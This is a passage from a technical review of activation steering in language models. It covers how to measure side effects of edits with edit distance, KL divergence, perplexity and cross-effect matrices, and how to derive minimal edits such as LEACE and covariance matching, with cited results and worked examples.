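| None beyond the released model | 0.314 | 0.560 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Trained on student writing | 0.382 | 0.795 | 0.151 | −0.026 |
| Also trained to prefer texts with the requested score | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

Replaying the recovered noise raised similarity in every row, so the noise does carry information about the original text. The effect was greatest in the model trained only on student writing, whose rewrites stayed very close to the originals and ignored the requested score. McNichols and colleagues attribute the contrast with the released model to the low probabilities the released model gives to student writing, including its mistakes. The noise needed to make the model generate such a text mostly reflects how badly the model predicted it.

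The distance between two texts therefore depends partly on how well the original model predicts the starting text. Starting from text that the original model generated avoids this problem. The multiplier β should also stay at 1. McNichols and colleagues used 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for a second dataset of university essays, which suited their aim. With fresh noise, however, β = 0.1 is equivalent to dividing the sampling temperature by ten, which makes likely tokens much more likely, so the output would no longer follow the edited model's distribution.

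On the university essays, replay raised the fully trained model's similarity from 0.224 to 0.477 but lowered its score agreement from 0.608 to 0.404. A rewrite can closely resemble its original because it failed to make the requested change. Likewise, an activation edit that does nothing has an edit distance of zero, so edit distance is informative only alongside a measure of the target effect.

### How token changes accumulate

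Suppose an edit has a 2% chance of changing each token, given that all earlier tokens are unchanged. A text of n tokens stays the same with probability 0.98ⁿ. This probability is 0.60 for 25 tokens and 0.02 for 200.

| Length in tokens | Probability that the text is identical | Average share of the text from the first change onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 76% |

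The edit is equally disruptive per token in every row, but if the texts had nothing in common after their first difference, the average edit distance would rise from 22% at 25 tokens to 76% at 200. Edit distances are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length.

The same arithmetic helps interpret the 10 to 15% figure for weight editing. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, on average 12% of a 25-token text will lie at or after the first change. A 1 or 2% chance per token could therefore explain the whole result, depending on how much the texts still share after they diverge. An average of 12% could come from slight changes in every continuation, or from complete changes in a few while most stayed identical.

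In real models, the chance that an edit changes a token depends on how probable the alternatives are. A weak edit can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied, but it takes a strong edit when one token is nearly certain, as "York" is after "New" in many contexts. The same edit can therefore produce a high distance on open-ended storytelling and a low one on factual answers, even if it is no stronger on the stories.

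Edit distance also mixes the edit's direct influence on later tokens with the effect of the first changed token. If the edited model writes "nurse" instead of "lawyer", the next sentence will probably mention a hospital. The unedited model would do much the same if someone forced it to write "nurse". A control can separate the two effects by forcing the unedited model to take the changed token, then letting it continue with the same noise. Any remaining difference between its text and the edited model's text comes from the edit's influence after that point.

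Edit distance also does not measure meaning. Changing the year in "The museum opened in 1887" to 1889 replaces one word in five, for a word-level distance of 0.20. "Visitors first entered the museum in 1887" means nearly the same as the original but scores 0.57. McNichols and colleagues asked four experienced English teachers to rate how similar rewritten summaries were to the originals. The teachers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with character-level similarity. Edit distance is therefore a rough guide to what a reader would notice, and a poor basis for judging an individual text.

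### Turning an edited activation back into text

Avitan and colleagues took a different route to the edited biography of Barry Wax, by changing an encoder's vector for the whole text and converting the result back into prose:

s' = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here s is the original text, enc is the encoder, f is the edit, and enc⁻¹ is a trained approximation to the encoder's inverse. To compute the approximation, one language model generates a first guess at the text from the target vector alone. A second model then revises the guess repeatedly, each time using the current guess, its encoder vector, and the difference between that vector and the target. The process stops when the vectors are close enough or it reaches a compute limit.

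Generated text can reveal changes nobody thought to look for, such as Barry Wax's move into family law. Researchers can also count such changes across many texts. Avitan and colleagues compared the words in 7,578 men's biographies before and after an edit towards female. The words that became more common included "Ms", "Mrs", "Marie" and "girl", and those that became less common included "himself".

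Edits towards male were also effective. Human readers judged 82% of originally female biographies to be about men after the edit, compared with 3% before. But they found the edited texts significantly less readable than the originals. The tests did not detect such a loss for edits towards female.

Avitan and colleagues erased gender with LEACE, which makes the smallest change to a vector that leaves linear classifiers unable to predict gender better than by always guessing the more common one. After the edit, readers took 66% of women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and only 8% of the edited texts were unclear about gender. A linear classifier could no longer detect gender in the vector, but the model writing the text still had to choose names and pronouns, and may have used the ones it produces by default.

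The text thus reflects both the edit and the model that turns the edited vector into text. A fair comparison is between the edited text and text that was encoded and decoded without an edit. Avitan and colleagues edited a single vector representing a whole text of up to 64 tokens, whereas a chatbot computes a new vector for each token at each layer. Their method shows which information an edit changes in a vector, but a chatbot's later layers might use that information differently.

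### Comparing the measures

Edit distance compares finished texts, whereas KL divergence compares next-token probabilities. Researchers can also use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, or semantic distance, which measures how much two texts differ in meaning.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on fixed text | Changes in next-token probabilities, including ones that alter no token | What happens in contexts that only the edited model creates |
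| KL divergence on the edited model's own text | Changes in the contexts that the edited model reaches | Material that the edited model has stopped producing |
| Perplexity | Ungrammatical or unusual text | Fluent text with different content |
| Edit distance with shared noise | Changes in the wording of particular texts | Whether a change in wording matters |
| Semantic distance | Changes of topic or overall meaning | Small changes with large consequences, such as a wrong date |

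KL divergence on fixed text takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Both models process the same tokens, and the investigator averages the divergence over the positions. However, the edited model never continues from tokens it generated itself. Suppose an edit raises the probability of some rare token from 0.1% to 2% at every position, and the edited model writes nonsense after producing it. On ordinary text, KL(original‖edited) is only 0.016 nats per token, but 98% of the edited model's 200-token texts will contain the rare token, compared with 18% of the original model's. Most of the damage comes after that token, and fixed text would rarely include a context in which the nonsense appears.

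The remedy is to let the edited model write and to compare the two models along the way. This gives the divergence between the two distributions over whole texts:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{y∼Q} [ Σₜ KL( Q(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

P is the original model, Q is the edited one, and E averages over texts y that the edited model writes. If the original model writes the texts instead, and P and Q swap places inside the sum, the formula gives KL(P‖Q). The direction of the divergence therefore depends on which model writes the texts. Neither kind of text can replace the other, because texts from the edited model reveal new faults, such as the nonsense above, while texts from the original model are better at revealing losses, such as a kind of answer that the edited model no longer gives.

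A figure in nats is hard to picture, but the race in Gumbel-max sampling offers a translation. If p and q are the two models' probabilities at one position, the chance that both choose the same token with shared noise is

Σ_v 1 / [ Σ_u max(p_u/p_v, q_u/q_v) ]

where v and u each run over the vocabulary. In the earlier example of a meeting that starts at nine, ten or noon, the edit had a KL(P‖Q) of 0.234 nats. By this formula, the two models choose different times in 30% of cases. No sampler could do better than 30% there, because the edit moved that much probability from "nine" to the other two answers.

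For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

exp[ −(1/N) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

and lower values mean that the text is easier to predict. Investigators often read a low value as a sign of fluency. Avitan and colleagues calculated it for their biographies with two language models:

| | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Converted to vectors and back, no edit | 18.17 | 52.58 |
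| Gender erased | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| Gender switched | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| Gender switched, stronger edit | 19.14 | 48.84 |

Switching gender left perplexity almost unchanged, even though readers saw a different gender in most of the texts. The largest fall in perplexity came from the conversion itself, which simplified the prose. Perplexity is therefore useful for detecting broken text but measures very little of the drift in content. It can also be misleading about quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. The two columns differ widely for the same originals, so a perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing which model calculated it.

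Semantic distance comes closest to measuring whether the text still means the same thing. The usual way to compute it is to encode both texts as vectors and take one minus their cosine similarity. The score depends on what the encoder represents. If the encoder represents gender, two biographies that differ only in gender will score above zero, even though the edit was meant to change gender. In principle, one could erase gender from both vectors before comparing them, but the score would be only as reliable as the erasure. The score can also be too low, because changing one digit or removing a "not" may barely move the vectors.

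All these measures count the intended change along with the drift, so on texts that the edit should alter, how to interpret them depends on what the designer chose to preserve. Edit distance and KL divergence also can't show that a model has become more likely to refuse requests or agree with false claims. Detecting such changes requires a separate score for each behaviour.

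## Measuring drift in other behaviours and abilities

To find out whether an edit that makes a chatbot flatter less also makes it refuse more requests, researchers have to score both behaviours with and without the edit. A fuller test repeats this for many behaviours and puts the results in a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a behaviour that an edit targets, and each column is a behaviour that the researchers score. Each cell gives the cross-effect, which is the change that the row's edit causes in the column's behaviour.

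### Building a cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues built a matrix for each of three open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviours they listed range from empathy and the use of analogies to caution about numbers and adding security checks to code. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector as a row only if it reliably changed its own behaviour, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector stayed in the columns, since an edit can still disturb them.

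A change in a behaviour is visible only where the behaviour has a chance to appear. "Book me a flight" gives a model a reason to ask a clarifying question but little reason to show empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They filled in each row as follows:

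1. Find the widest range of edit strengths, negative and positive, over which the text stays coherent. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the text must not become too repetitive.
2. Take five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers to every prompt at each strength.
3. Have a separate model, Gemma-4-31B, score each answer for all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4.
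4. For each prompt and each scored behaviour, fit a straight line of score against edit strength, then average the slopes over the 96 prompts.
5. Multiply the average slope by the width of the range, which gives the total change in judge points.

With α for edit strength, ᾱ for its mean and s for the score, the slope for one prompt is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ)s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and a model's average scores for initiative are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3. The slope of the least-squares line is 0.013/0.001 = 13 points per unit of strength. The strengths span 0.04, so the edit shifts initiative by 0.52 points in total. The line uses all 20 answers to the prompt, so one odd answer has little influence.

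A matrix this large would contain many false alarms without a correction for the number of tests. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 cells on Gemma-3-4B. Even if no edit had any side effect, about 172 would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/3,432, and counts the first k cells as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant cells to about 5%. After the correction, 1,124 cells were significant, so perhaps 56 of them are false alarms.

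Each matrix required about 128,000 generated answers. When the researchers rebuilt the matrices from each half of the prompts separately, the cells ranked in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

### The size and pattern of the side effects

About a third of the cells were significant on Gemma-3-4B and about half on the other two models, so an average edit shifted 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The number also varied between edits. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

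The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. This is the change from the most negative strength to the most positive, so editing at full strength in one direction would shift scores by roughly half as much. The largest shifts are easy to notice. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. In a small control test, random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects don't come simply from disturbing the activations.

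A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Edits that increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching also make answers less brief, and edits that make answers briefer reduce all three. Many vectors with quite different names therefore partly control how much the model elaborates.

Ong and colleagues checked whether the same pattern could come from a judge that gave longer answers higher scores, or from overlap in meaning among the 67 behaviours. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variation in the side effects. On unedited answers, the leading pattern in the scores explained only 9 to 10% of their variance, far less than expected if the definitions overlapped enough to produce the result. The edits themselves therefore seem to make the behaviours change together.

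Checking only whether answers have become longer or shorter would miss much of the drift, because for about half of the significant cells, most of the effect lies outside the shared pattern. On the two Gemma models, most of the effect on the core safety behaviours also lies outside it, while on Qwen the shared pattern accounts for more of that effect.

### Why similar vectors are a poor warning

Comparing two vectors takes a fraction of a second, but it can't replace the matrix, because a low cosine similarity doesn't reliably show that two edits won't interfere. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it must get a sign wrong whenever two edits have opposite effects on each other, as those for thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty do. Such reversals make up 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways. They are not just noise in the matrix, since 174 of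 the 182 pairs with enough data held up when Ong and colleagues applied a stricter test.

A whitened cosine, which first rescales each direction by how much ordinary activations vary along it, explained the most variation in side effects, at 23%. It was the best measure on both Gemma models, but on Qwen the plain cosine did better, explaining 19%. A designer can't know which cosine to use on a new model without building the matrix that the cosines were meant to replace.

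The shortcut also fails as a safety check. A common version compares a new vector with the model's refusal direction and passes the vector if the two are nearly perpendicular, but an edit that passes can still weaken refusals. If the check worked, edits more similar to the refusal direction would raise refusals more. The correlations between similarity and change in refusals were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. These values are uncertain because there were only about 50 edits per model, but the data rule out anything above a weak positive correlation.

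### Forecasting side effects from unedited runs

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the side effects of an edit without running it. Their forecast needs the steering vector and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the model, with the activations and judge scores for each. It has two trained parts. One is a probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, a linear formula that estimates the behaviour's score from the activation four or five layers after the edit. The other is a matrix W that estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the edit's layer. For an edit along vᵢ, the forecast is

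predicted effect on behaviour j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

W describes how the edit changes as it passes through the model, and the probe measures the result. The vector that produces a behaviour and the probe that recognises it can point in different directions, so the forecast effect of steering one behaviour on a second behaviour's score can differ from the effect of steering the second on the first's score. Suppose W leaves the edit unchanged, thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and uncertainty disclosure has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.2, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then changes the disclosure score by 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.2, while steering towards disclosure changes the thoroughness score by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

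To test the method, the researchers held out one behaviour at a time and predicted its whole row or column. They excluded between 21 and 30 of the 67 behaviours because the probes couldn't recognise them reliably in unedited text. Among the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

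Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on this test, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the effects of an edit, where its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.79 and 0.91, so the forecast still misses most of what could be predicted. It can also cover behaviours that have no working steering vector, which a comparison of vectors cannot.

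The flagged cells included only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of measured side effects, although the forecast direction was correct for 90 to 97% of those. Designers therefore have reason to take a flagged effect seriously, but they can't assume that an unflagged effect will be small.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured than on which edit caused it. Some behaviours change under almost any edit, and the behaviour explains 34 to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5 to 15% for the edit. A list of the behaviours that changed most under earlier edits is a better predictor of large effects than the forecast. When each method was used to pick five behaviours per edit, 42 to 54% of the picks from the list were among the largest effects, compared with 25 to 34% of those from the forecast. Making the list requires measuring a matrix of edits and their effects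 on each behaviour, but using it to decide what to test first then takes little work.

### Abilities, related behaviours and difficult conditions

A cross-effect matrix shows which behaviours change on ordinary prompts, but designers often worry more specifically that an edit will damage a particular behaviour they need to keep. Goyal and Daumé define specificity as the extent to which an edit changes only its target, and they distinguish three kinds. General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robustness specificity means that it also preserves those related behaviours when the inputs differ from the ones used to build the edit, including inputs designed to cause failures.

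They tested all three on two edits. One reduces overrefusal, and the other makes a model follow a passage supplied with the question even if the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The second edit is useful when the passage is more up to date.

| | Overrefusal edit | Faithfulness edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect | The model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | The model answers from the supplied passage |
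| General specificity | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics |
| Control specificity | The model refuses plainly harmful requests | The model answers from memory when there is no passage |
| Robustness specificity | The model refuses harmful requests that someone has disguised | The model answers from memory when the passage is irrelevant |

For each entry, the researchers subtracted the original model's score from the edited model's. They built edits in five ways, on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each edit came from 256 training examples, and they used another 100 examples to choose its strength and position.

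The loss of robustness after the overrefusal edits might seem to be a special problem of safety training, which people deliberately try to get round. The faithfulness edits show that it isn't. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after a difference-of-means edit:

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
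| Qwen 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

In the first column, an answer is correct if it matches the passage. In the other two, it is correct if it matches the answer in the original dataset. For example, a question about who won the American college basketball championship in 1994 comes with an irrelevant passage that names the 1996 winner. The edited models became much worse at such questions, though they could still answer almost as many as before when there was no passage. The most likely explanation is that the edit made them rely on whatever passage they received, without making them better at judging whether it answers the question. The other four ways of building the edit gave the same result.

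Goyal and Daumé also tried adding examples of the related behaviour, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, to the data from which they built the edits, but the results were much the same. Their explanation for the overrefusal edits is that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so an edit that makes the model more willing to answer the harmless ones also affects the disguised ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the activations, which fits the result but doesn't establish the cause.

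The edits mostly preserved general abilities. One exception involved a method that trains the vector directly to make a set of example answers more probable. When the researchers used it to reduce overrefusal in Qwen 7B, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

Finding no significant loss can be weak evidence that an edit left an ability intact. On Llama 8B, the difference-of-means edit against overrefusal lowered the knowledge score by 7 points, which did not count as significant. Gemma 2B scored zero on the mathematics test before any edit, mainly because it did not follow the formatting instructions, so its score could not fall. Goyal and Daumé regraded its answers more leniently to check that the edits had not made it worse.

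### Steering one safety property and testing the rest

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of behaviours. The researchers steer refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. When they steer one of these, they measure side effects on the others and on behaviours they never steer, including reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily. Their benchmark, originally called SteeringControl, uses 18 datasets and five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

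With y for the original score on a dataset and y′ for the score after the edit, both between 0 and 1, the two summary measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's datasets

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)² over the other datasets]

Raising the target's score from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so effectiveness is 0.25. If one other score rises by 0.10 and another falls by 0.10, their average change is zero but entanglement is 0.10, because squaring the changes stops them from cancelling. Entanglement therefore counts improvements and losses alike, which suits a measure of drift, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse.

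Entanglement was below 0.02 for reasoning, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. For social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, it was about 0.05 on Gemma and Qwen and above 0.10 on Llama. The usual checks of fluency and benchmark accuracy therefore measure drift where these edits cause the least. These averages come from edits that had passed a filter on token probabilities, which required an average KL divergence of at most 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement, so the filter reduces drift, but edits that passed it still changed other behaviours.

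Edits that suppressed refusal also tended to make the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Their effects on prejudice and morality varied by model. Llama scored much worse on both, while Qwen's scores barely changed.

The edits against social bias closed less than 20% of the remaining gap, perhaps because the models already scored well. The benchmark measures implicit bias with multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes, and explicit bias by asking whether the model agrees with toxic statements about a group. On Qwen, one version of the edit that reduced implicit bias could increase explicit bias, so testing only one kind could show an improvement while the other gets worse. Bias edits also changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated, in ways that Siu and colleagues call unpredictable.

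After steering against hallucination, Gemma agreed with left-leaning political statements more often and Llama less often. The full *SteeringSafety* paper reports maximum shifts of 25% to the right and 28% to the left, but the conference's abstract gives 21% and 19%. With either pair of figures, averaging the two shifts would suggest that the edits barely change political answers, because the shifts are in opposite directions.

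Drift also depends on how the vector is built. Siu and colleagues reduced unsupported factual claims in Llama with two vectors, one computed as a difference of means and the other as the direction along which the activations varied most. The first made the model contradict supplied texts more often, and the second less often. Drift is specific to the combination of method, model and target, so a test of one vector for "less hallucination" is poor evidence about the drift caused by another vector with the same purpose.

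### Better reasoning or a shifted label

An edit can also raise the target score without producing the ability the score is meant to measure. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with simple logic questions. The model reads a statement such as "Alice is married to Bob" and decides whether a second statement follows from it ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct identified none of 4,957 contradictions. Its accuracy was still about 70%, because the correct answer to about 70% of the questions was "entailment".

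To correct this, the researchers took the difference between the model's mean activations on questions it got right and on those it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied the edit only to the kinds of question whose answer is "contradiction", accuracy on those questions rose to 100% and nothing else changed. An edit that only made the word "contradiction" more likely would get the same result, since that was the right answer every time the edit was on, so these results don't show that the edit repaired the model's reasoning without drift.

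Their test, called cross-rule transfer, distinguishes the two explanations:

1. Find kinds of question that the unedited model answers correctly at least 95% of the time and that use the same two labels.
2. Apply the edit to all of those questions.
3. Count how many answers become wrong, and how many of the wrong answers are the label that the edit was meant to encourage.

An edit that improved the model's reasoning should have left these answers unchanged, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model gave 298 false answers of "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos also found that adding a constant directly to the label's score had the same effect as the vector on three other reasoning tests. A vector built instead from the main direction of variation in the activations lowered accuracy to 44.2% on the questions the model had been answering correctly.

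Standard checks for side effects would have missed the problem. The answer to a trivia question is never "entailment" or "contradiction", so a model can answer correctly even if its preference between those two words has completely changed. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the letter effect with NormBank, where an edit acted on the form of the answer more than on its meaning.

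The case against this vector is strong, but it rests mainly on one small model. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the entailment questions rose from 45.2% to 74.2% after the edit. That model had originally answered too few of them correctly for the test to apply, so the rise is not evidence of better reasoning. An edit too weak to change any answer would also pass the test. To show that an edit repaired something, researchers also need evidence that the same edit, at the same strength, still corrects the original errors when they don't specify which questions it should act on.

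### Unlisted behaviours, unreliable judges and hidden opposites

Tests that score a chosen list of behaviours miss changes in any behaviour that isn't on the list. Siu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't measure how much a model elaborates, although elaboration dominates the side effects that Ong and colleagues found. Someone who used only the benchmark could find that sycophancy had risen without noticing that the answers had also doubled in length. A longer list reduces the problem but can't remove it, so it is also useful to read some of the edited text, or to compare its vocabulary with the original's, as Avitan and colleagues did with biographies. Most of these tests also use short prompts and single answers, so they would miss drift that builds up over a long conversation.

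The scores depend on the judge. Ong and colleagues had a second model from a different developer rescore some of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. Two language models can share mistakes, though, so they also compared the judge's scores with a person's on 15 important behaviours, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.70 on 20 answers for each. Only four behaviours passed: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. Initiative and the use of examples, which account for several of the largest shifts in the matrix, both failed.

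The human check was weak. The single rater was one of the paper's authors, who corrected ratings that a language model had drafted, and twenty answers are too few for a precise correlation. The matrix is therefore good evidence that edits change answers in ways a language model consistently detects, but weaker evidence that people would give those changes the same names.

Averages can hide real changes. If an edit makes a model more cautious on half of the prompts and less cautious on the other half by the same amount, the average slope is zero and the cell shows no change. Ong and colleagues looked at the six kinds of prompt separately on Gemma-3-4B. After they removed each pair's average effect, the remaining effects in one half of the prompts had a correlation of only 0.28 with those in the other half. With 16 prompts of each kind, the data are too noisy to show reliably where an edit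 helps and where it hurts.

A straight-line fit can also miss a change when a behaviour increases whether the edit is positive or negative. If the scores across the five strengths are 2.5, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5, the fitted slope is zero. Ong and colleagues tested for curves and found only mild ones, but they tested only cells whose slopes were already significant, which excludes the cells where a symmetrical curve would go undetected. Plotting the average score at each strength would reveal such a curve. Reporting how widely the slopes vary between prompts would reveal prompts whose scores change in opposite directions, and it would need no new answers because the significance test already uses that variation.

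## Calculating the least disturbing edit from activation statistics

A designer who has decided what an edit should preserve can often calculate the edit without training anything. Most of the formulas use the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, of a model's activations on a sample of text. The entry in row i and column j of Σ measures how much the i-th and j-th entries of the activation rise and fall together. Each formula gives the smallest edit that meets some requirement, so the drift it prevents depends on the requirement and on how the formula measures size.

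### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

LEACE, which Avitan and colleagues used to erase gender from biographies, makes groups of activations indistinguishable to linear classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that giving every group the same mean activation is enough. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so groups with equal means get equal average scores. If the classifier's loss is convex, as in ordinary logistic regression, replacing each activation with its group's mean can't raise the average loss. When the group means are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than one that ignores the activation.

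For a concept with two groups, the edit is

h' = h − m · [mᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

Here m is the difference between the two groups' means, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of both groups together. The fraction is a number that estimates how strongly the activation shows the concept, and the edit subtracts that multiple of m from the activation. The general formula also covers more than two groups and covariance matrices that have no inverse.

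Suppose activations have two entries with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Biographies of women and of men, in equal numbers, differ on average by m = (1, 0). The fraction is then h₁ − 0.8h₂, and subtracting it from the first entry leaves 0.8h₂, the best linear prediction of the first entry from the second. The second entry has the same average in both groups, so the new first entry does too. Setting the first entry to zero would also make the means equal, but the average squared change to the activation would be 1, compared with 0.36 for LEACE.

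LEACE changes the reading along any direction in proportion to the difference between the two groups' average readings, so it doesn't affect readings that have the same average in both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear eraser makes a smaller average squared change, however the directions are weighted. Because all the weight can be on one direction, this is also true of each reading individually.

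The researchers tested the method on biographies encoded by BERT, a language model from 2018. After the edit, a classifier that predicted people's professions was right 77.3% of the time, down from 79.3%. The typical gap between women and men in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Erasing a concept therefore doesn't stop a classifier trained afterwards from treating the groups differently.

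Equal averages over all biographies can also hide differences within a profession. Suppose a reading is +1 for female nurses and male lawyers, and −1 for male nurses and female lawyers. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average zero, so LEACE would change nothing, yet among nurses the reading reveals gender perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each class of a task. It also describes SPLINCE, which erases a concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a task label chosen by the designer, such as profession. With this extra requirement, the edit is at least as large as LEACE's.

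### Moving one group to match another

Erasing gender doesn't make a biography about a woman. For that, the edit has to move activations from men's biographies to where those from women's biographies lie, and leave the women's alone. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive the smallest such edits. If the edited group only has to match the target group's mean, the answer is

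h' = h + μ_target − μ_source

The least disturbing edit that matches the means adds the same vector, μ_target − μ_source, to every activation. The average edit has to equal this difference, and letting the edit vary between activations would only increase the average squared change. This justifies the most common steering vector in theory, but only when the goal is to match means and straight-line distance is the right measure of change.

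Two groups with the same mean can still have different spreads. Singh and colleagues therefore also match the covariance:

h' = μ_target + A(h − μ_source), with A = Σ_s^(−½) (Σ_s^½ Σ_t Σ_s^½)^½ Σ_s^(−½)

Here Σ_s and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of the source and target groups. If each activation has a single entry, A is the target group's standard deviation divided by the source group's, so if the source group is twice as spread out as the target, the edit halves each activation's distance from the mean. Edited activations are, on average, as far from the target group as from each other. If both groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the edit also turns the source distribution into the target distribution with the least average squared movement.

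Both edits require knowing which activations belong to the source group. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network that identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time. They then trained profession classifiers on the edited vectors. The gap in the table is again the typical difference in accuracy between women and men.

| | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
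|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Matching the mean | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| Matching mean and covariance | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

Matching the covariance reduced the gap most on all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. After this edit, about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label as the activation, as expected by chance.

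The trade-off was less favourable in generated text. Singh and colleagues edited GPT-2 Large as it continued 10,000 harmless prompts, changing only the activations that lay closer to the average for toxic text than to the average for non-toxic text. Matching the mean lowered the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariance as well lowered it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean alone and to 30.7 with both. DExperts, an older method that uses additional trained models, lowered toxicity to 2% with a perplexity of 27.2, so the smallest change in activations didn't give the best trade-off in the text.

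Matching one group's activations to another's also transfers every other average difference between the groups. If women in the sample are more often health workers, editing the men's biographies to match the women's also gives them the women's average reading for health work.

Singh and colleagues measured how much such correlations reduce accuracy, using tweets in two dialects of American English. When the two dialects had the same mix of positive and negative tweets, moving one dialect's activations to match the other's lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive, accuracy after the edit was only 63.5%, because dialect and sentiment were hard to separate.

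### Weighting the directions

A designer may care more about some changes than others, even if they are equally large. Let δ = h' − h be the edit, d the target direction and b the required change in the reading along d. If f is a reading to protect, the edit changes it by f·δ. Averaging the square of that change over many such readings gives δᵀΣδ, where Σ is now the average of ffᵀ. The designer's problem is to

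minimise δᵀΣδ subject to dᵀδ = b

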